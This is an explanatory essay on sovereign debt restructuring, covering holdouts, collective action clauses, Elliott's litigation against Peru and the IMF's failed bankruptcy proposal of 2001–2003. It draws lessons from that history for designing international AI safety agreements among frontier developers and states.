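# Contracts or treaties: what sovereign debt restructuring teaches about international AI safety agreements

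## Holdouts, free riders, contracts and treaties

Sovereign debt restructuring changes the terms of debts that a government cannot pay in full, usually so that it pays less or pays later. International AI safety agreements are commitments by companies or states to limit the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, for instance by testing a model before releasing it. In both, a deal may make the group better off while any single member does better still by staying out. Governments, lawyers and investors have worked on this problem in sovereign debt since the mid-1990s. In 2001 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, proposed a treaty to create a bankruptcy procedure, but the proposal had failed by 2003. Clauses in bond contracts that let a majority of creditors bind the rest became standard instead. States and companies that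 want AI safety agreements now face a similar choice between binding treaties and a combination of contracts and shared standards.

### Sovereign bonds and why states cannot go bankrupt

A government can borrow by taking a loan or by selling bonds. A loan usually comes from one lender or a group of banks, and the government repays it over several years. According to *What Is Sovereign Debt?* (Abbas and Pienkowski, 2022), a bond goes to hundreds or thousands of creditors, and the whole sum normally falls due on a single date. Holders can resell their bonds, so a government in trouble may not know whom it owes. Each bond issue, or series, has its own terms and holders, and a country usually has many series outstanding.

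The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) counts 561 international bond issues, worth $720 billion in total, by 74 governments outside the euro area between June 2020 and June 2025. But in emerging markets, domestic debt made up three quarters of all government debt at the end of 2024. Private creditors held about two thirds of those governments' external debt at the end of 2023, mostly as bonds.

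The R Street Institute's *Countries don't go bankrupt?* (2016) attributes the remark in its title to Walter Wriston, chairman of Citibank from 1967 to 1984. The remark is legally correct, but it was a disastrous guide to lending, since many governments that had borrowed heavily from American banks defaulted in the 1980s. It is correct partly because of how US law defines a debtor. *Restructuring Ruritania* (Oman, 2025) explains that only a person or a municipality can be a debtor under the US Bankruptcy Code, and that the Code's definition of "person" excludes governmental units. No international court offers countries a bankruptcy process either.

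Bankruptcy law gives an insolvent American company two protections that a state lacks. The automatic stay halts creditors' lawsuits while the company reorganises, and the cramdown lets a court impose new terms on creditors who object. Oman argues, against the usual, more pessimistic view, that American courts could give states both protections through the equity receivership, which courts used to reorganise insolvent railroads in the nineteenth century. The theory is untested and would apply only to debt governed by American law.

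Creditors can sue because governments routinely waive their immunity in international bond contracts, and American courts act on the waiver. CORE Econ's *Public debt*, an online economics text, says that sovereign states rarely give the permission a lawsuit against them requires, which is a poor description of these bonds. Collecting the money is the hard part, because most property of a foreign state in the United States is immune from seizure unless it serves a commercial purpose. A patient creditor can still win, as the hedge fund Elliott Associates did when it collected billions of dollars from Argentina after more than a decade of litigation.

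### Why New York and English law govern most international bonds

Every bond contract names the law that governs it. Investors care which law it is because a parliament can rewrite contracts under its own law, even after the bonds are sold, to cut the payments, change the currency or alter the voting rules. It cannot do this to bonds under foreign law. Chamon, Schumacher and Trebesch (2018), in *Foreign-law bonds*, point to Greece, whose parliament changed the terms of its domestic-law bonds in 2012 but could not change the others. Holders of more than half of the foreign-law bonds refused the restructuring, and Greece kept paying them in full.

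Investors accept lower yields for this protection mainly when they fear default. Chamon and colleagues compared the yields (the returns buyers demanded) on foreign-law and domestic-law bonds in the euro area between 2006 and 2013. In calm times foreign law made little difference, and governments sometimes paid slightly more under it. But a rise of ten percentage points in the probability of default was associated with a foreign-law yield about 0.2 percentage points lower than the domestic one, and in Greece the effect was more than twice as large.

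According to the IMF, New York law governed 59% of international sovereign bond issuance between June 2020 and June 2025, and English law governed 39%. The split reflects the markets where banks sell the bonds. Dollar bonds issued on Wall Street carry New York law, while those issued in the offshore "Eurodollar" market are likely to carry English law. Nearly all of this debt therefore falls under two legal systems, neither of which belongs to the countries most likely to default.

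### The holdout: one hundred creditors

In a restructuring, the state typically offers to exchange its old bonds for new ones, which may have a lower face value, a lower interest rate or a later repayment date. Delay alone can cause a large loss. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 payable in ten years is worth about $61 today. A creditor who declines the exchange keeps the old bond and, unless its terms provide otherwise, the right to full payment.

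Suppose a state owes $1 million to each of a hundred creditors but can find only $60 million. If all of them accept an equal reduction, each receives 60 cents on the dollar. If some refuse and the state pays them in full to end their lawsuits, less is left for the others.

| Creditors who refuse | Paid to them | Left for the others | Each of the others receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $60 million | 60 cents on the dollar |
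| 1 | $1 million | $59 million | 59.6 cents |
| 30 | $30 million | $30 million | 42.9 cents |
| 60 | $60 million | $0 | nothing |

A holdout is a creditor who rejects a restructuring that most others accept, hoping to be paid in full. Among 100 creditors, a lone holdout gains $400,000 over the equal deal, while the others lose about $4,000 each, which is hardly worth a fight. But every creditor can make the same calculation. With 30 holdouts, each creditor who accepts is $171,000 worse off than under the equal deal, and creditors who expected this would not have accepted. With more than 60, there is too little money to pay even the holdouts in full. Holding out therefore pays only if enough other creditors accept, because the deal collapses if too many refuse.

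How much holdouts gain depends on whether the state is willing to pay them. Greece paid its foreign-law holdouts, while Argentina refused and spent years in court. A state may find extra money for holdouts, in which case its taxpayers bear the cost and the other creditors may lose nothing. Still, the possibility that holdouts will be paid in full is enough to make creditors hesitate to accept a restructuring. This possibility matters more with bonds than it did with the bank loans of the 1970s and early 1980s, when a fairly small group of similar banks held the debt and could agree among themselves.

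Now suppose all hundred bonds contain a collective action clause, which lets a set majority of bondholders, here 75%, change the payment terms for everyone. If seventy-five creditors accept 60 cents, the twenty-five who voted no also receive 60 cents, so they no longer gain an extra 40 cents by refusing. A creditor may still vote no because it believes the state can afford more, but it cannot let the others take the loss and then collect in full.

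The same example shows two weaknesses in the clause. First, anyone who buys twenty-six of the hundred bonds can defeat the vote. Oman notes that the bonds of distressed countries trade at a steep discount, and at 30 cents on the dollar those twenty-six would cost $7.8 million. Second, Schwarcz (2017) stresses in *Sovereign Debt Restructuring and English Governing Law* that a clause ordinarily binds only the parties to the contract that contains it. If thirty of the creditors hold an older series without the clause, the other seventy can vote unanimously and still end up with 42.9 cents on the dollar. Lawyers later wrote clauses that count votes across several series, but these also apply only to the bonds that contain them.

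### The free rider: five AI developers

The second example concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Suppose there are five, and each can take a safety precaution, such as delaying a release for further tests. A developer that takes the precaution loses 3 units, but all five developers, including that one, gain 1 unit each, perhaps because a serious accident at any company would hurt the whole industry. The table shows what one developer ends up with, depending on what the other four do.

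| Number of others taking the precaution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer takes it too | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The developer does not | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If all five developers take the precaution, each gains 2. If one skips it, that developer gains 4 and the others gain 1 each. If none takes it, they all get 0. Whatever the others do, a developer does better by 2 if it skips the precaution, so five companies that each follow their own interest end at 0, although all of them would prefer that everyone take it.

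A free rider benefits from others' restraint or sacrifice without contributing its share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this pattern of payoffs a many-party Prisoner's Dilemma and counts restraint as a contribution, alongside money or effort. It also observes that a free rider problem can exist without any free riders, because when nobody contributes, there is no benefit to enjoy.

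If four of the five developers vote that all five must take the precaution, the fifth can ignore the result and still collect its 4, even though 80% is more than the majority that bound every bondholder in the first example. The dissenting bondholders could not ignore their vote, because each had bought a bond that contained the voting rule, and the payment they wanted was a payment under that bond. The fifth developer has signed nothing, and it gets the benefit without having to claim it from anyone. If it had agreed beforehand to accept majority decisions, and a court could make it pay more than 2 for a breach, the vote would work much as it does among bondholders.

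A contract among the four still gives each of them a gain of 1, compared with 0 if nobody acts. It also guards against defection inside the group, since any of the four could raise its own gain from 1 to 3 by dropping out while the other three carried on. The contract does not bind the fifth, which has to be brought in some other way. The four could pay it to join. Joining lowers the fifth's gain by 2 and raises each of the others' by 1, so any payment between 2 and 4 leaves all five better off, though it also rewards the company that waited. A government could impose a penalty above 2, and so could a gatekeeper, a firm or authority whose product or approval others cannot do without. For example, a supplier of AI chips could sell only to developers that accepted the precaution. The fifth developer would then consent by contract because it needs the chips.

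It is unclear how closely real precautions resemble this example. The trap exists only because the developer's own benefit, 1, is smaller than its cost, 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when there are few contributors and the good is important, a member may do best by contributing, even if the same member would leave the work to others once many contribute. There are few frontier developers. Protecting a model against theft may well be worth the cost to its developer, since the model is valuable property, but a long delay while rivals release their products probably is not. An agreement is most needed for precautions like the delay, where the developer's cost exceeds its own benefit.

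### Contract, pledge, statute and treaty

The four instruments that come up throughout the debate on AI agreements differ in whom they bind, who enforces them, and whose consent they need to start.

| | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Whose consent it needs to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties, including later buyers of a bond | Courts, when a party sues | Every party's |
| Pledge | Nobody in law | Nobody; critics, customers and voters can apply pressure | Only that of the company or state making it |
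| Statute | Everyone within the legislature's reach, willing or not | Courts and public authorities | The legislature's, and that of any other body the constitution requires |
| Treaty | The states that join | Other member states, sometimes a treaty body or tribunal | Each member state's, often with its parliament's approval |

A bond contract with a majority clause needs each investor's agreement only once, when the investor buys the bond. After that, a majority can change the payment terms over the objections of the rest. According to the IMF, sovereign loan agreements currently require every lender to consent to such a change, so one bank can hold up the others.

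A pledge is a public commitment that no court or treaty body can enforce as such. It is the easiest option to start and to leave. In the example of the five developers, a pledge changes the outcome only if a company that breaks it loses more than 2 in reputation or business.

A statute can bind people who never agreed to it. *Legislative pathways to sovereign debt relief* (2025), published by the Bretton Woods Project, an organisation that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, describes a bill proposed in New York, S2333. The bill would let a majority vote bind all holders of sovereign debt under New York law, whatever their existing contracts provide. Such a law would bind the thirty creditors with the older series if New York law governed their bonds. Schwarcz proposes that the British Parliament pass a similar law for debt under English law, with an option to cover bonds already sold. A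 statute applies only within the legislature's authority, so lenders who dislike a New York law may try to put their contracts under another one, just as a company that dislikes a country's AI rules may consider moving.

Among states, a treaty binds only those that join it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force is "binding upon the parties to it", and a party may not use its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. A treaty usually reaches private companies and bondholders only when member states write its rules into their own law. The IMF's failed proposal, the Sovereign Debt Restructuring Mechanism (SDRM), would have worked this way, with states agreeing to it and creditors bound by it as they are by a statute. The term "statutory approach" therefore covers both laws and treaties that bind creditors whatever their contracts provide, while the "contractual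 approach" binds parties only through agreements they have entered.

### Holdouts, free riders and veto players

Holdouts and free riders need different remedies, which is easy to miss because people often use the same label for both. CORE Econ, for example, describes funds that buy defaulted bonds cheaply and demand full repayment as "free riding" on the debt relief that others have granted. This is true in the broad sense that the funds' gain depends on other people's sacrifice.

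Miceli (2009), in *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use*, distinguishes free riders from holdouts with examples from outside finance. Taxation is the remedy when free riders will not pay for a public good, and eminent domain, the state's power to force a sale, is the remedy when a holdout will not sell land that a large project needs. The collective action clause resembles eminent domain because it removes the holdout's right to refuse and gives the holdout the same terms as everyone else. The clause has no effect on a party with no bond to exchange. Taxation is the closer parallel for the fifth AI developer, because somebody has to change what it gains by staying out.

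A veto player is an individual or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy (Tsebelis 2002, *Veto Players*). In the United States, the constitution makes the president, the House and the Senate veto players. The more veto players there are and the further apart their views, the harder it is to change existing policy. Unlike a holdout or a free rider, a veto player need not profit from anyone's sacrifice and may simply prefer things as they are. The SDRM failed partly because the US Treasury opposed it. The Treasury was withholding support that a new rule needed, rather than holding out for full payment on a bond.

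The owner of twenty-six bonds in the example looks like a veto player because the deal cannot pass without that owner's vote. But this creditor is resisting a particular deal under an existing voting rule, and a rule that counts votes across more bonds can make the blocking position more expensive. The supporters of the SDRM could not make such a change and had to win over the opponents or find another route.

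The same state can also change roles as an AI treaty develops. A state that refuses to sign is a veto player if the treaty cannot take effect without its signature. It becomes a free rider if the others go ahead and it enjoys the added safety while its own companies keep racing. Concessions in the text may win over a veto player. A free rider already has most of what it wants, so a better text will not persuade it to join unless membership brings something it cannot get outside the treaty.

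## Unanimous consent in New York bonds and the failed appeals to change it, 1995–2001

In the mid-1990s, a government usually needed every holder's consent to reduce or delay payments on a bond under New York law. Under English law, holders of 75% of a series could typically approve such a change for all holders. According to the IMF's *Collective Action Clauses in Sovereign Bond Contracts* (2002), no statute or regulation prevented a government from including a clause in a New York bond that let a majority bind the rest. Yet at the end of 2001, American law governed 59% of the $354 billion of international sovereign bonds in the IMF's count, and few of those bonds had the clause. German-law bonds, another 10% of the total, also lacked it.

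### Where the two rules came from

English lawyers began writing majority clauses into company bonds in the nineteenth century. England had no equivalent of American bankruptcy reorganisation, so a few bondholders could block a rescue and force a company into liquidation, even when most holders preferred to keep it operating. Bondholders asked for the clause as protection against such minorities, and governments that borrowed under English law adopted the same wording.

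In the United States, the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 forbids these clauses in corporate bonds. Its architects thought bankruptcy was a better way to deal with a failing company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the ban does not cover foreign governments' bonds. But in the usual account, lawyers in the 1990s had little experience with sovereign bonds and copied the corporate form when drafting them. Foreign governments therefore ended up with the unanimity rule even though they had no access to the bankruptcy court that made it tolerable for companies.

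Weidemaier and Gulati (2013), in *A People's History of Collective Action Clauses*, reject this account, or at least its assumption of ignorance. They collected about 2,700 sovereign bond contracts and sales documents from 1823 to 2012. A Czechoslovak bond of the early 1920s already let a majority of holders at a meeting bind all the others, and a Belgian loan of 1936 had a similar clause. A League of Nations committee discussed both in 1939 but preferred to rely on trustees and other bondholder representatives.

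Two old bonds are weak evidence of what a lawyer knew in 1995, since the market had been nearly dormant for sixty years. The English-law bonds of the 1990s are better evidence. American institutions held Russia's dollar bonds, which had majority clauses, and some governments routinely used New York law for one currency and English law for another. Lawyers may have copied the unanimity rule into sovereign bonds, but ignorance of the alternative is a poor explanation for why they kept it.

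### From banks to bondholders

The banks that lent to governments in the 1970s and early 1980s could coordinate partly because their regulators could press them to accept a deal. After a wave of defaults, the banks agreed in the early 1990s to exchange their bad loans for tradable securities called Brady bonds, named after US Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady. Trading in Brady bonds opened the way for new bond issues, and governments soon owed money to scattered investors whom no regulator could bring together.

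Many officials and economists expected chaos if a country had to restructure such bonds. *Public Symbol in Private Contract* (Gelpern and Gulati, 2006), an interview study of how the clauses later spread, describes how strong this belief was when Mexico nearly defaulted in 1994–95. The bonds at the centre of that crisis, the *tesobonos*, promised payments linked to the dollar but were under Mexican law, so Mexico could have changed their terms by decree. Few people were willing to risk it, and the United States led a $50 billion rescue instead.

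Majority clauses in New York bonds would not have helped with the *tesobonos*. But the rescue was unpopular, and governments wanted private lenders to bear more of the losses next time. Making bonds easier to restructure seemed a way to do this without a bailout.

### The reports of 1996 and 1998

At their Halifax summit in June 1995, the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies asked the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a slightly larger club of rich countries, to study the problem. The resulting report, *The resolution of sovereign liquidity crises*, came out in May 1996. The Group's working party rejected an international bankruptcy procedure as neither feasible nor appropriate for the foreseeable future. It argued that countries had had little need for legal protection from creditors and that nobody could force them to submit to a bankruptcy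 court.

The working party favoured three additions to bond contracts. The first would give bondholders a common representative, the second would let a qualified majority change the terms, and the third would make creditors share whatever they recovered from the debtor, including the proceeds of a successful lawsuit. But the working party insisted that the change had to be "a market-led process" and left the decision to borrowers and investors, with officials lending support "as appropriate".

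By 1998 a crisis had spread from Asia to other continents, and a broader group of governments tried again. The Working Group on International Financial Crises (1998) endorsed the same three clauses and called them "collective action clauses". It recommended that governments consider promoting the clauses in financial centres, encouraging countries about to issue bonds to use them, and examining their use in governments' own foreign bonds. The group admitted that the clauses would not settle disputes between holders of different kinds of debt, and that older bonds without them would remain outstanding for years.

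Mexico and the United States chaired this group, and Argentina and Brazil were members. The three Latin American countries were among the largest bond issuers, yet they kept selling New York bonds with the unanimity rule after their own representatives had recommended the alternative.

According to *Comments on the Reports on the International Financial Architecture* (1999), some respondents to the 1998 report wanted real pressure, such as making IMF lending depend on the clauses or closing major financial centres to bonds without them. Others replied that compulsory clauses would make it harder for developing countries to borrow, and that any change should be voluntary.

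The voluntary approach had almost no effect. IMF staff calculated that if every new bond in the major markets had included majority clauses from May 1996, New York-style bonds without them would have made up about 28% of the stock at the end of 2001, instead of 59%. The IMF could have used its lending to press for the clauses, but did not. Between January 1995 and April 2002, countries sold 215 international bonds without the clauses while they had IMF lending arrangements. These bonds were worth $117 billion, or 41% of the value of all international bonds sold by governments in that period. Canada and the United Kingdom set an example by putting the clauses into some of their own foreign-currency bonds, but emerging-market governments did not follow.

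### Why borrowers and investors refused

Borrowers feared that investors would demand a higher interest rate from a country that asked for an easier way to restructure, because it might look as if it expected to need one. Investors worried that a government in trouble could pressure its domestic banks and pension funds to vote for a bad deal that would then bind foreigners who had rejected it. They also doubted that clauses in some of a country's bonds would help much while its other bonds lacked them.

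The 1998 working group recognized that majority clauses could raise interest rates by making default more likely, or lower them by making its aftermath shorter and more predictable. Most studies that compared English-law with New York-law bonds found no consistent penalty for the clauses. One by the economists Barry Eichengreen and Ashoka Mody found that strong borrowers paid less with English-style terms and weak borrowers paid more. IMF staff cautioned that such results depended heavily on the statistical method, because nobody could observe two bonds that were identical except for the clause. Borrowers therefore had little evidence for their fear of higher rates, but a finance minister could not rule it out, especially in a country with weak credit.

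### How a worse clause can stay standard

Boilerplate is standard wording that lawyers copy from deal to deal. In *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, Kahan and Klausner (1996) explain why sophisticated parties may keep using a term that doesn't suit them, although orthodox economics suggests that a term they keep using probably does.

A contract term that many issuers have already used offers learning benefits, because lawyers have found the drafting errors, courts may have ruled on what the words mean, and investors know how to price it. The term also offers network benefits if many issuers keep using it, because courts will go on clarifying it and lawyers and analysts will stay familiar with it. An issuer that changes its wording faces switching costs: it gives up both kinds of benefit and must pay to draft the new term and explain it to buyers.

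Suppose a majority clause would save an issuer $2 million on average by making a future restructuring easier, but using whichever wording is unusual at the time would cost it $5 million in extra interest and legal work. The table shows the issuer's gain or loss compared with everyone using the unanimity rule.

| | Others keep unanimity | Others use majority clauses |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer keeps unanimity | 0 | −$5 million |
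| The issuer uses a majority clause | −$3 million | +$2 million |

Everyone would be better off with majority clauses, but the first issuer to change loses $3 million, so each waits for another to go first. In reality, delayed benefits make this worse, because the first issuer pays at once but the clause becomes fully useful only when all the issuer's bonds contain it. IMF staff estimated in 2002 that even if every new bond included the clause, about 80% of the total stock would have it by 2010 and 90% by 2019.

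Once most issuers have changed, however, the same forces support the new term, and an issuer that went back to unanimity would lose money. Bond issuers therefore need a push to move together, but no enforcement after that. The five AI developers in the earlier example face a harder problem, because each gains by skipping the precaution even when all the others take it.

Lawyers can add to the inertia. Clients find it hard to judge a draft's quality and tend to judge a lawyer by how the contract turns out. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer a familiar term with predictable results to a new one that would probably serve the client better.

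Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, tested the theory on clauses common in corporate bonds in the late 1980s that protected investors against certain events. They found moderate to strong support for learning or network effects and for switching costs. They also found that the banks that sold the bonds significantly influenced the wording. The theory fits sovereign bonds well, but the persistence of unanimity does not prove it, because investors may simply have liked a rule that let each of them refuse a reduction.

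### The clauses that nobody noticed

In 1997 Kazakhstan sold $350 million of notes under New York law that let holders of 75% of the notes change the main payment terms. Bulgaria, Egypt, Lebanon and Qatar also issued New York bonds with majority clauses in this period. Gelpern and Gulati found that officials and academics paid no attention to these bonds until after Mexico issued its own in 2003. When the 1998 working group looked for precedents, it cited bonds under English law.

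The change may have been an accident. Gugiatti and Richards, who studied these bonds, noted that the London offices of New York law firms had prepared all of the bonds. They suggested that the lawyers chose New York law because they knew it, then copied the other terms from an English form. The governments seemed unaware of the change or indifferent to it. Weidemaier and Gulati doubt that the clauses were a mistake.

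The first issuers did not suffer the penalty that others feared. This is only weak evidence against the boilerplate theory, because these issuers aimed the bonds at European buyers, who were used to majority clauses, and did not register them for public sale in the United States. Nobody noticed the change, so it could not send a bad signal or persuade other countries to follow. A larger borrower selling to American investors, with the financial press watching, still had reason to expect a different reception.

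### Peru and Ecuador

Until the late 1990s, the danger from holdouts in sovereign debt was largely a prediction. In 1996 Elliott Associates paid about $11.4 million for Peru-guaranteed debts of two Peruvian banks, with a face value of about $20.7 million. It refused the exchange into Brady bonds that other creditors accepted, and sued in New York. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 1998 under a state law against buying debts in order to sue on them. The appeals court reversed in 1999, reasoning that Elliott mainly wanted to be paid and would sue only if Peru refused to pay.

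Elliott won a judgment of more than $55 million but still had to collect it. In September 2000 it persuaded a Brussels court to stop the clearing house Euroclear from passing on interest payments to holders of Peru's Brady bonds. Elliott argued that Peru had promised to treat its debts equally and so could not pay other creditors without paying Elliott. Facing default on its debt to the creditors who had cooperated, Peru settled for about $58 million, five times what Elliott had paid for its claim. A similar argument later succeeded against Argentina in New York.

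The case made holding out look far more profitable, but it was weak support for majority clauses in bonds, because Elliott owned old bank debt, which a bond clause would not have covered.

Ecuador had meanwhile found a way to put pressure on holdouts without a majority clause. It had defaulted on its Brady bonds in 1999, and in August 2000 it offered to exchange them for new bonds worth less. Changing the payment terms of the old bonds required every holder's consent, but a majority could change most other terms. Ecuador therefore asked holders who accepted the offer to vote, as they gave up their old bonds, for amendments that made those bonds less attractive, such as removing the duty to keep them listed on a stock exchange. Lawyers call these votes exit consents.

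Under a simple majority rule, the departing holders of sixty bonds out of a hundred could strip these protections from the other forty. The remaining holders would keep their right to full payment, but their bonds would be harder to sell or enforce. A holder who expected most others to accept therefore had a reason to accept too, whereas bondholders are usually tempted to hold out. Nearly all of Ecuador's bondholders took the offer. Ecuador then paid the rest the overdue interest on their old bonds, which ended the default and the risk of a lawsuit.

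The exchange weakened the case for majority clauses, because a country had restructured New York bonds without them and without the predicted deadlock. But it also showed investors that the unanimity rule protected them less than they had thought. In January 2001, some directors on the IMF's executive board suggested that investors who disliked exit consents might now prefer an open majority rule.

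Investors had not yet drawn that conclusion by the middle of 2001. Lee Buchheit, a partner at Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Ecuador, had already explained the remedy to practitioners in a 1998 trade journal article, *Majority action clauses may help resolve debt crises*. But borrowers feared the cost, investors wanted to keep their individual rights, and governments would not compel either group. The *Trade and Development Report, 2001*, from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, noted that years of meetings had produced no agreement on how to involve private creditors in resolving crises. A treaty seemed even less likely than new contracts. The IMF had studied bankruptcy for states several times during the previous decade, but its most powerful member governments had never asked it to go further.

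## The IMF's bankruptcy proposal and its defeat, 2001–2003

In September 2001 US Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill told the Senate Banking Committee that he wanted "an agreement on international bankruptcy law", so that governments could go bankrupt "instead of socialising the costs of bad decisions" (Bretton Woods Project, *O'Neill supports bankruptcy mechanism*, 2001). The IMF had until then only studied the idea, and now its most powerful member was asking for it. O'Neill objected to bailouts. When the IMF lends to a government that cannot pay its debts, much of the money may go to private creditors who had charged high interest for taking the risk of default.

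Anne Krueger, a Stanford economist, had just become the IMF's second-in-command. She owed the job partly to John Taylor, a colleague there who now ran international affairs at the Treasury. In *Anne Krueger's remarks on John Taylor's Role at the Treasury*, Krueger (2025) recalls that Taylor called her in May 2001 to ask whether she would consider the post, then forwarded her name to the IMF's Managing Director. Within a year, Krueger and Taylor were promoting rival plans for restructuring sovereign debt.

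Krueger presented her proposal in Washington on 26 November 2001, in a speech called *A New Approach to Sovereign Debt Restructuring* (2001). She warned that even with unanimous support it would take at least two or three years to set up, so it had no bearing on the IMF's talks with Argentina. Argentina stopped paying its debts the following month.

### How the mechanism would have worked

Krueger's proposal, the SDRM, borrowed from bankruptcy law. Company bankruptcy was a poor model because a court can sell off a company's assets if its reorganisation fails, and creditors can sometimes take the company over. Krueger (2002) found a closer parallel in Chapter 9 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which covers cities. Only the city can start a Chapter 9 case, and the court may not interfere with its political powers or its revenue.

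In the 2001 version, a country would begin by asking the IMF to endorse a temporary halt to its debt payments. The IMF would agree if the debt was unsustainable, meaning that no feasible economic policies could restore the country's ability to pay without a significant debt reduction.

The IMF's endorsement would start a stay on creditors' lawsuits, probably lasting some months. The stay would be useful even with a majority vote that bound every creditor. A creditor's only chance to collect in full would be to win in court before the vote, so the prospect of a vote can encourage early lawsuits.

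During the stay, the government could not favour some creditors over others and would have to follow economic policies that the IMF supported. It would probably also need exchange controls, which limit how much money people can move abroad. The IMF could renew the stay after reviewing the country's conduct, but creditors would have to agree to any extension beyond a maximum period.

A country in this position still has to pay for imports. A bank that lends it $10 million helps all the creditors, because a functioning economy can repay more of its debt. But the bank alone bears the risk that its new loan will be restructured along with the old ones, which creates a free rider problem among creditors. The pamphlet proposed letting a large majority of creditors vote to give new loans priority over existing private debt. Such a vote can solve the problem because it binds the private creditors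 who benefit from the new loans.

The most important part of the plan was the vote on the new payment terms, which would count bonds, bank loans and other private claims together. In the earlier example of a hundred creditors, seventy could not bind the thirty who held an older series. If the SDRM required 75%, the seventy would need only five of the thirty to agree, and the result would bind the other twenty-five. The vote would also apply to existing debts, so countries would not have to wait for their old bonds to mature.

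The pamphlet proposed a new judicial body to verify creditors' claims and settle disputes. Without verification, a dishonest government could issue debt to a friendly company, take an equal claim on that company in return, and have it vote to reduce what the government owed everyone else. The IMF was badly placed to do this checking itself, because it is a creditor and its members include both debtor and creditor governments.

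Krueger expected countries to use the SDRM rarely. Most companies in countries with good bankruptcy laws restructure out of court, because everyone knows what a court could do if the talks failed.

### Taylor's alternative

Wall Street disliked the idea that the IMF could approve a halt to payments, and the Treasury had its own concerns. On 1 April 2002 Krueger gave an update at the Institute for International Economics in Washington. *New Approaches to Sovereign Debt Restructuring* (2002), a pamphlet published that month, described a version that left the decisions to the country and a majority of its creditors. The IMF would influence them only through its lending.

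Taylor addressed the same audience the next day. In his speech, which the State Department published as *Treasury's Taylor Calls For New Debt Restructuring Process* (2002), he proposed that governments and investors write three clauses into their contracts. The first was the familiar majority clause. Under the second, a representative would negotiate for the bondholders, and only this representative could sue. The third would bar bondholders from going to court during a cooling-off period of perhaps 60 days after a government announced a restructuring.

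Blustein's *Washington Post* article *IMF Crisis Plan Torpedoed* (2002) reported that Taylor's comments had "effectively doomed" Krueger's plan. It also quoted Daniel Tarullo, formerly President Clinton's chief international economic adviser, who expected little from majority clauses without "carrots and sticks". Officials had been recommending the clauses since 1996 with almost no effect. Taylor did suggest, as incentives, that the IMF could require the clauses from countries that wanted its loans, or charge slightly less to countries that used them.

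Taylor described the IMF's plan as one in which the Fund or a new body could "step in and impose its decisions on the process". This was an unfair description of the revised version and only partly true of the first, in which the IMF would have controlled the stay but not the terms of the deal. In 2025 Krueger recalled that the SDRM would have had the power to set the terms, which is no more accurate. She had said in 2001 that the debtor and its creditors would still decide the outcome.

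Both plans would let a majority of creditors bind the rest, and both aimed to reduce the need for bailouts. Truman (2002), a former Treasury official, called Krueger's plan "SDRM-lite" and Taylor's "SDRM-very-lite". The San Francisco Fed's *Towards a Sovereign Debt Restructuring Mechanism* pointed out that a country could have both. Krueger herself thought majority clauses were worth having, particularly for countries that were short of cash but able to pay in the long run.

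The main disagreement was over whether contracts would be enough. Krueger doubted that borrowers would adopt the clauses, since governments in trouble preferred to leave them out to show they intended to pay. Even if every contract used the same words, courts in different countries might interpret them differently. A clause that counted votes across all of a country's debts would be even harder to introduce, because some creditors would demand contracts without it and so gain an advantage over the rest. Taylor preferred to put clauses into each bond or loan separately and let arbitrators resolve any inconsistencies. But arbitrators also get their authority from contracts, so they could do nothing about a creditor whose contract did not provide for arbitration.

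### What was left by April 2003

The IMF kept working on the SDRM for another year. According to an IMF (2003) notice, the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the ministers and central bank governors who guide the Fund, asked in September 2002 for a concrete proposal by the following April. The final version, set out in the IMF's *Report of the Managing Director to the International Monetary and Financial Committee* (2003), was much weaker than earlier ones.

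| | Speech, November 2001 | Pamphlet, April 2002 | Final proposal, April 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the procedure | The country, with the IMF's endorsement | The country, with the IMF's endorsement as one option | The country alone |
| When lawsuits stop | Once the IMF endorses the request | Undecided; one option was an initial 90-day stay | Only if creditors approve |
| Who approves the new terms | A large majority of creditors | A large majority of creditors, with the IMF's approval as one option | Creditors holding 75% of the verified claims |
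| Domestic debt | Possibly covered | Undecided | Not covered if it is under the country's own law |
| Foreign debts of local companies | Possibly covered by the stay | Undecided | Not covered |

The IMF had reasons beyond conceding to creditors for dropping the automatic stay. The staff paper *Proposed Features of a Sovereign Debt Restructuring Mechanism* (February 2003) argued that a stay would be unfair unless the government also stopped paying everyone, because creditors who could not sue would see others get paid. But a general halt to payments can hurt a country more than a company. Local banks often hold a lot of government debt, so depositors may rush to withdraw their savings. Long-term bondholders can demand full repayment at once. Creditors who see a halt coming also have more reason to pull their money out beforehand. A number of the IMF's executive directors still wanted an automatic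 stay.

The final proposal relied on weaker protections. Creditors holding 75% of the claims could vote for a stay, or the dispute forum could halt a particular lawsuit if the creditors or their committee agreed. Another rule reduced the reward for suing by counting any money a creditor seized through the courts towards its restructured claim. If a creditor with a $1 million claim seized $300,000 and the creditors then accepted a 40% reduction, it would have $300,000 of its $600,000 claim left to collect and would have gained nothing by suing. The rule would not deter a creditor who expected to seize more than $600,000, because the proposal did not require creditors to return the excess.

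Excluding domestic debt mattered less than it might seem, because a parliament can already rewrite debt governed by its own country's law, as Greece's did in 2012. Before creditors voted, the government would also have to tell them how it planned to treat the excluded debts. The IMF had never intended to include its own loans or those of the development banks. In December 2002 its directors also preferred to leave out debts owed to other governments, at least at first, but the final report left the question open.

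The vote across different debts survived, and it would have made blocking a deal far more expensive. Suppose a country had $40 billion of covered debt in eighty series of $500 million each. Under ordinary majority clauses, a fund could block the vote in one series by buying a little over $125 million of that series. Under the SDRM, it would need a little over $10 billion of the country's debt. The advantage would shrink if the government divided its creditors into classes to offer them different terms, because 75% of each class would then have to agree.

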